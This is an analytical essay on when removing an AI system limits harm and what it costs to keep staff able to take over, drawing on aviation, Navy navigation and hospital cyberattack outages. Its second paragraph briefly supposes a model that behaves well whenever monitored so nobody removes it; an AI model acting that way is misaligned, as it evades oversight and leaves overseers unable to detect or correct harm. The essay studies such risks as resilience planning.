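Removing an AI system is most useful when its harm comes from many separate errors, such as misread scans, unfair loan decisions or insecure code, because each day without the faulty system prevents some of them. Removal is less useful when the harm comes very fast. In 2012 a fault in the trading firm Knight Capital's software lost the company $440 million in under an hour. At that rate, ten minutes spent deciding whether to switch it off would have cost over $70 million. In such cases, the stop has to be automatic, and the fallback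 may be to do nothing until people have checked the system.

Removal also fails when nobody controls all the copies, as with open-weight or stolen models. Nobody would have a reason to remove a model that behaved well whenever it was monitored, and O'Brien and colleagues consider such behavior possible in advanced AI. For such a model, *d* in the formula for the option's value would be close to zero, however good the fallback was.

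Some harm is complete before anyone notices. If a model gives somebody a workable design for a dangerous virus, the developer can close the account and prevent the next such answer, but can't take back the design. In such cases, *R* is at least as large as *S*, and the exit option is worth nothing. Only tests and restrictions before use can help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that relying on a fallback may sometimes be riskier than limiting the role of AI in the first place, as with the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

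## What it costs to keep people able to take over

Even where removing an AI system would stop the harm, somebody still has to do the work afterwards. If people are to do it, their employer has to keep them in practice through the years when the AI does the work well.

Suppose an office of 100 people used to handle 1,000 cases a day, or ten each. With AI, 30 people handle the same 1,000, 300 of which are urgent. If the AI is removed and the 30 still have their full skill, they can handle 300 cases a day, so the urgent work gets done and the rest waits. If their unaided speed has fallen to 70% of what it was, they can handle only 210, which leaves 90 urgent cases undone every day.

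The staff would speed up as they relearned. At the learning speed used earlier for Lambiotte's model, and with a five-day week, the backlog would level off at about 2,250 urgent cases. It wouldn't shrink after that, because even fully skilled staff can only just keep up with new cases. The office also has no margin for illness, since with three people off sick, the other 27 can handle at most 270 cases.

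### Working without AI one day in ten

The simplest way to keep the skill is to keep using it. If three of the 30 people work without AI each day, in rotation, they handle 30 cases while the other 27 handle 900 with it. The office loses 70 cases a day, or 7% of its output, and could make that up by hiring a little over two people. Their wages would use up about 3% of what the office saved by cutting 70 jobs.

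Whether one day in ten is enough is much less certain. In Lambiotte's equations, the skill of somebody who works unaided for a share *f* of the time settles at

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*k*),

where *k* is the speed of forgetting divided by the speed of learning. If the two speeds are equal, one day in ten preserves only 10% of full skill. If people learn 20 times as fast as they forget, it preserves 69%, and at 100 times, 92%. Real staff may do better than this, since they still see cases while they use AI, but nobody seems to have measured *k* for office work.

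The colonoscopy studies come closest to a test with AI, and their results conflict on whether unaided skill falls. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they were doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than one day in ten. An office that chose one day in ten would be guessing, and would need to test people's unaided speed every few months to find out whether it had guessed right.

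Staff could instead attempt some cases alone before they see the AI's answer. A case takes 48 minutes unaided and about 14 with AI. If each person works out one case alone in an eight-hour day, the office again handles about 930 cases. Staff get immediate feedback by comparing the two answers, and may catch some of the AI's mistakes. But they don't practise running a whole day's queue, and may not try hard if they know the answer is coming. The evidence for this measure is indirect, and comes from the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who chose to write their own code.

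A third arrangement is a core of staff who never use AI. Three such people would reduce output by the same 70 cases a day. If the AI disappeared, they would handle 30 cases and their 27 colleagues, at 70% speed, would handle 189, making 219 in all. Rotation gives the office more capacity without the AI as long as it keeps average skill above 73%. The core is more useful for teaching the others and for judging whether a new AI system's answers are good, but it is fragile, because two resignations would leave only one person in it.

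### What airlines have learned about practice

Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says pilots must be able to fly an entire flight by hand. It encourages them to practise on ordinary flights, flying the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically. The captain decides each time whether conditions are suitable. The guidance warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

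A quota such as one day in ten seems easier to defend in an office than in a cockpit, because office workers don't have to consider the weather. Aviation's experience of leaving manual flying to discretion hasn't been encouraging. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined nine randomly chosen airlines three years after the FAA had urged airlines to promote manual flying. Two discouraged it in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such conditions. Only two of the nine analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot.

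That audit is ten years old, but some of the same problems remain. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade press article, reports on a survey of just over 20 airlines. Some respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because the airline's monitoring software might flag small deviations, and that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. An office that ranks staff by cases per hour would also discourage them from practising unless it left practice out of the figures.

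Practice also carries risks. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is more cautious than the FAA and wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights (*Manual Flight Training and Operations*, 2025). Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain altitude. A hospital faces a similar choice if the staff who read its scans find fewer cancers without AI. It could have them practise on old scans, or have AI check their unaided readings before patients get their results.

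Employers can't rely on people's own sense of how good they are. In a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, described in the Inspector General's audit, 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet the pilots' average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. The choice of test matters too. According to the FAA's guidance, pilots know the usual hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their real skill, so the FAA suggests adding unexpected ones. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble with reasoning than with handling the aircraft, so a good test should also make people work out what is going on.

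### Three hours with the stars

The US Navy abandoned a manual skill, navigating by the stars, and later brought it back. Sailors can find their position by measuring the angles of stars above the horizon with a sextant, but GPS is faster and far more accurate. The Naval Academy stopped teaching the method in 2006. Rear Admiral Michael White, who ran the Navy's training, told Michigan Public (2016) that young officers had needed the time to learn a complex electronic navigation system, and that "we don't have infinite training time available."

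In 2015 the Naval Academy put star navigation back into a compulsory course. An officer there told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that computers are great but "there's no backup". Accounts differ on whether fear of cyberattacks prompted the change, but a ship can also lose its electronics in more ordinary ways. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes an instructor, Alex Reardon, who was at sea when flooding in the generators cut all power to his ship. He found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable navigating by the stars.

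*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, reports that the new lessons take only three hours. A student told HeraldNet that the lessons taught the theory well but that learning to use a sextant in practice could take a year. The Navy therefore spends little time on the lessons and gains little immediate ability from them. The main benefit is that it could rebuild the skill faster, since it keeps some instructors and a current textbook, and its officers know that the method exists. The lessons it restored for navigators in 2011 probably did more for its ships, because navigators are the people who would have to use the skill.

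Even a skilled navigator using a sextant may misjudge a ship's position by several miles. That is accurate enough for crossing an ocean, but not for entering a harbour. A fallback can be much worse than the system it replaces and still be worth having, as long as it covers the tasks that can't wait.

### How hospitals cope without computers

Hospitals know more than most organisations about working without their computers for weeks. In October 2021 hackers locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, and full recovery took eight weeks. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compared those weeks with the same period in 2019. Weekly operations fell from 243 to 143 and emergency visits from 2,480 to 2,084, but heart catheterisations hardly changed (27 and 28). The hospital postponed planned operations, had senior doctors decide who needed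 tests or a bed, and asked ambulances to take milder cases elsewhere.

This is the office's plan on a larger scale. Urgent work continues while the rest waits or goes to somebody else, which may strain neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one health provider to disruptions at nearby emergency departments that hadn't been attacked. If every hospital in a region lost the same AI tool at once, none of them could send patients to a neighbouring hospital.

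Ireland came closer to that situation in May 2021, when its health service switched off all its computer systems after a cyberattack. Recovery took more than four months. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, interviewed 36 staff in groups. Many colleagues had never kept records on paper, so more experienced staff had to teach them. The attack barely affected services that still used paper, but radiotherapy stopped completely, and staff couldn't even look up which patients to warn. One participant described working days of more than 16 hours. Staff kept much of the service going, but the work was very hard on them, and a health service can't count on always having people who remember how to work on paper.

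*Impact of trauma hospital ransomware attack on surgical residency training* (2018) reports a similar generational gap at a US hospital, where trainee surgeons who had grown up with computers adapted poorly to working on paper.

Preparation seems to help with short outages. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes a London intensive care unit with a written plan that switched to paper during an eight-hour failure and kept its service running. The hospital as a whole had no such plan, which delayed the diagnosis of the fault. But when electronic records failed in southern Sweden, the number of patients in one emergency department doubled even though staff had recently used the backup routines, according to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*.

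In these cases, the hospitals lost their records, test results and email, but their doctors had been making clinical decisions every day and still knew how. A hospital that loses only its AI tool for reading scans keeps its records but may lack people who can read the scans. Downtime procedures are therefore a good model for organising a return to human work, but weak evidence about whether staff would have the skill for it.

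### Can you prove it in 72 hours?

One proposal from the AI safety community would require important institutions to prove they can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. In its main example, a chemical plant would decide in advance what triggers a switch to human control and who can order it. The plant would then measure how long operators take to stabilise the process by hand, and record how many of its staff had taken part in a drill. When the AI came back, it would at first only give advice while people stayed in control. The proposal's test case is an imaginary exercise, so nobody yet knows how a real plant would do.

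If the office ran a drill like this by switching its AI off for three working days a year, it would complete 2,100 to 2,400 fewer cases, depending on its staff's skill. That is about 1% of a year's output, far less than it would lose to practice. The drill would do little to maintain anyone's skill, but managers could use it to check whether the practice was working.

A 72-hour test is too short because people can get through three days by working longer hours. At 70% speed, the 30 staff handle 210 cases in an eight-hour day but 315 in a twelve-hour one. They would pass the test and then fall behind in the second week, when they could no longer keep up those hours. Quarles' *Joint Commission Issues Sentinel Event Alert on Cybersecurity in Health Care*, a law firm's summary of advice from the main US hospital accreditor, says hospitals should be ready to work without critical technology for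 four weeks. The hospitals' association AHA (2023) uses the same figure, and both the Israeli and Irish outages lasted longer than that.

No hospital is going to switch off its AI for a four-week drill. A better test might keep the three days but hold staff to normal hours and count how many urgent cases they finish. If they can keep up with urgent cases during normal hours, they can probably do so for a month. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert on cybersecurity in healthcare* (2023) adds that all staff should prepare, not only the IT department. The drill should therefore include whoever is normally on duty, including beginners.

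### When only 15 people are left

Suppose better AI later lets 15 people handle the 1,000 cases. Without it, they could handle 150 a day at full skill or 105 at 70% speed. Practising without AI one day in ten now reduces output by 85 cases a day instead of 70, because people get more done in an hour with AI. Even if practice kept everyone at full skill, half the urgent work would go undone without the AI, and twelve-hour days would raise the total only to 225. Training can no longer solve the problem, so the office needs more people.

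It could keep a list of former staff to call back. With the 15 at full skill, it would need another 150 cases a day, or 22 people working at 70% speed. If the number of former staff it could reach fell by a fifth each year, as assumed earlier, about 64 of the 85 who had left would still be available after 15 months, but only 18 after seven years. At 70% speed, those 18 would bring the total to 276 cases a day, and by then they would probably be slower than that.

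Paying people to stay on the list could help, much as armies pay reservists. If a worker costs €60,000 a year, bringing in 22 former staff for five days a year would cost about €26,000, compared with €900,000 for 15 more permanent employees. It is also unclear whether five days is enough to keep anyone at 70%.

Written records are cheaper still. *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Finnish accounting firm wrote operating instructions once its staff had relearned their work, then automated only the routine steps again so that accountants stayed in control. The study doesn't show whether this has protected their skills. It also describes a telecoms company that stored instructions and designs for its automated processes centrally, but local offices found that much of the material didn't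 fit their needs. Instructions that nobody uses tend to become inaccurate without anyone noticing. The office could avoid this by having people follow and correct the manual on their unaided days.

New staff have to learn the skill before they can maintain it. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots learning to fly its A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before using the automation. If the office hired three people a year and had each work unaided for 60 days, it would lose at most 4,200 cases a year, or 1.7% of its output. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports having new staff start unaided, though it covered only a single session.

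| Measure | Cost in the 30-person office | Evidence with AI | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | 7% of output for one day in ten | Conflicting colonoscopy studies | Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately |
| Unaided attempt before the AI's answer | 7% for one case per person per day | Indirect, from programmers learning new code | Little |
| Core of staff who don't use AI | 7% for three people | Mathematical models only | Irish services that still used paper |
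| Drill with the system off | About 1% for three days a year | One informal exercise in radiotherapy planning | Hospital outages and pilot training |
| Training that begins unaided | Up to 1.7% | One randomised trial of a single session | Airbus's training plan |
| Call-back list | A few days' pay per person each year | Rehiring within a year or two | Little |
| Written records | Some staff time | None | Accounting and telecoms software |

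Most of these measures are therefore borrowed, and even in aviation and hospitals there is stronger evidence for the problem than for any particular remedy. In an interview by Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, researchers who studied the accounting firm suggested other measures, including workshops on unusual cases and audits in which staff justify the AI's output. These proposals also still need testing.

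### Who pays?

Practising one day in ten means the 30-person office needs extra staff, who cost about €135,000 a year. Suppose the AI fails once in ten years, for 20 working days, and practice keeps people at full skill instead of 70%. Practice then prevents delays to 90 urgent cases on each day of the outage, which averages out to 180 cases a year over the decade. Each prevented delay costs about €750, or more if staff would have relearned quickly during the outage. That seems a bargain for a cancer scan, but for most insurance claims it would be cheaper to apologise and pay compensation.

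Saving an urgent case costs about three times as much in the smaller office. Keeping 15 extra people costs €900,000 and saves 390 urgent cases a year, or roughly €2,300 per case. Practice adds no further cost because half the staff's time is spare, but a manager will find it hard to defend 15 salaries for people the office doesn't need on an ordinary day.

A competitor that skips all this can charge less for the same service, and in most years its customers won't see any difference. When a loss does come, much of it falls on customers, neighbouring organisations and staff working 16-hour days, rather than on the firm that saved the money.

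The Navy may have brought back star navigation without waiting for a disaster because it has no cheaper rivals and the ships at risk are its own. Companies do have rivals, so they probably need a rule that applies to all of them. The FAA now requires every major US airline to train pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals, so no airline loses business to another by doing so. Exit-plan rules could do the same for banks and insurers if supervisors used them to check whether staff can work unaided. Where keeping these skills mostly benefits the public, as at a hospital that takes other hospitals' patients in an emergency, there is a good case for public money.

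### Which work deserves it?

Keeping people practised enough to take over from an AI system makes most sense when an interruption would do severe harm, people would relearn the work too slowly to prevent that harm, and no independent substitute could take over. If any of these conditions is missing, there is usually a cheaper option. An advertising agency can go a week without new copy. A team that could relearn a simple sorting task in two days can wait until it has to. An office with older software that still works can use that instead. Another company's AI counts as a substitute only if it would keep working through whatever stopped the first.

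Reading mammograms seems to meet all three conditions. Delays can cost lives, new readers take years to train, and rival tools may miss the same tumours. Most insurance claims don't meet them, but a few might, such as emergency payments to people whose homes have burned down. An insurer could keep a small team in practice on those claims and let the skill lapse for the rest. Splitting the work like this can save more money than any training scheme, since the amount of urgent work determines how many people must be kept as a fallback. If the office found that only 150 of its 300 urgent cases couldn't wait, even the 15 remaining staff could cover them at full skill.

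Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers Athow interviewed, admits that it is hard to decide which skills to keep, because a skill that looks redundant now may be needed later. He suggests that companies ask how likely a tool is to become unavailable and what else could make the old skill necessary again. The Naval Academy misjudged this but reversed its decision within nine years, while it could still find people to teach the subject. For work that might one day meet all three conditions, a few hours of teaching and a manual that somebody has used recently are probably worthwhile, even where a full day of practice every fortnight isn't.
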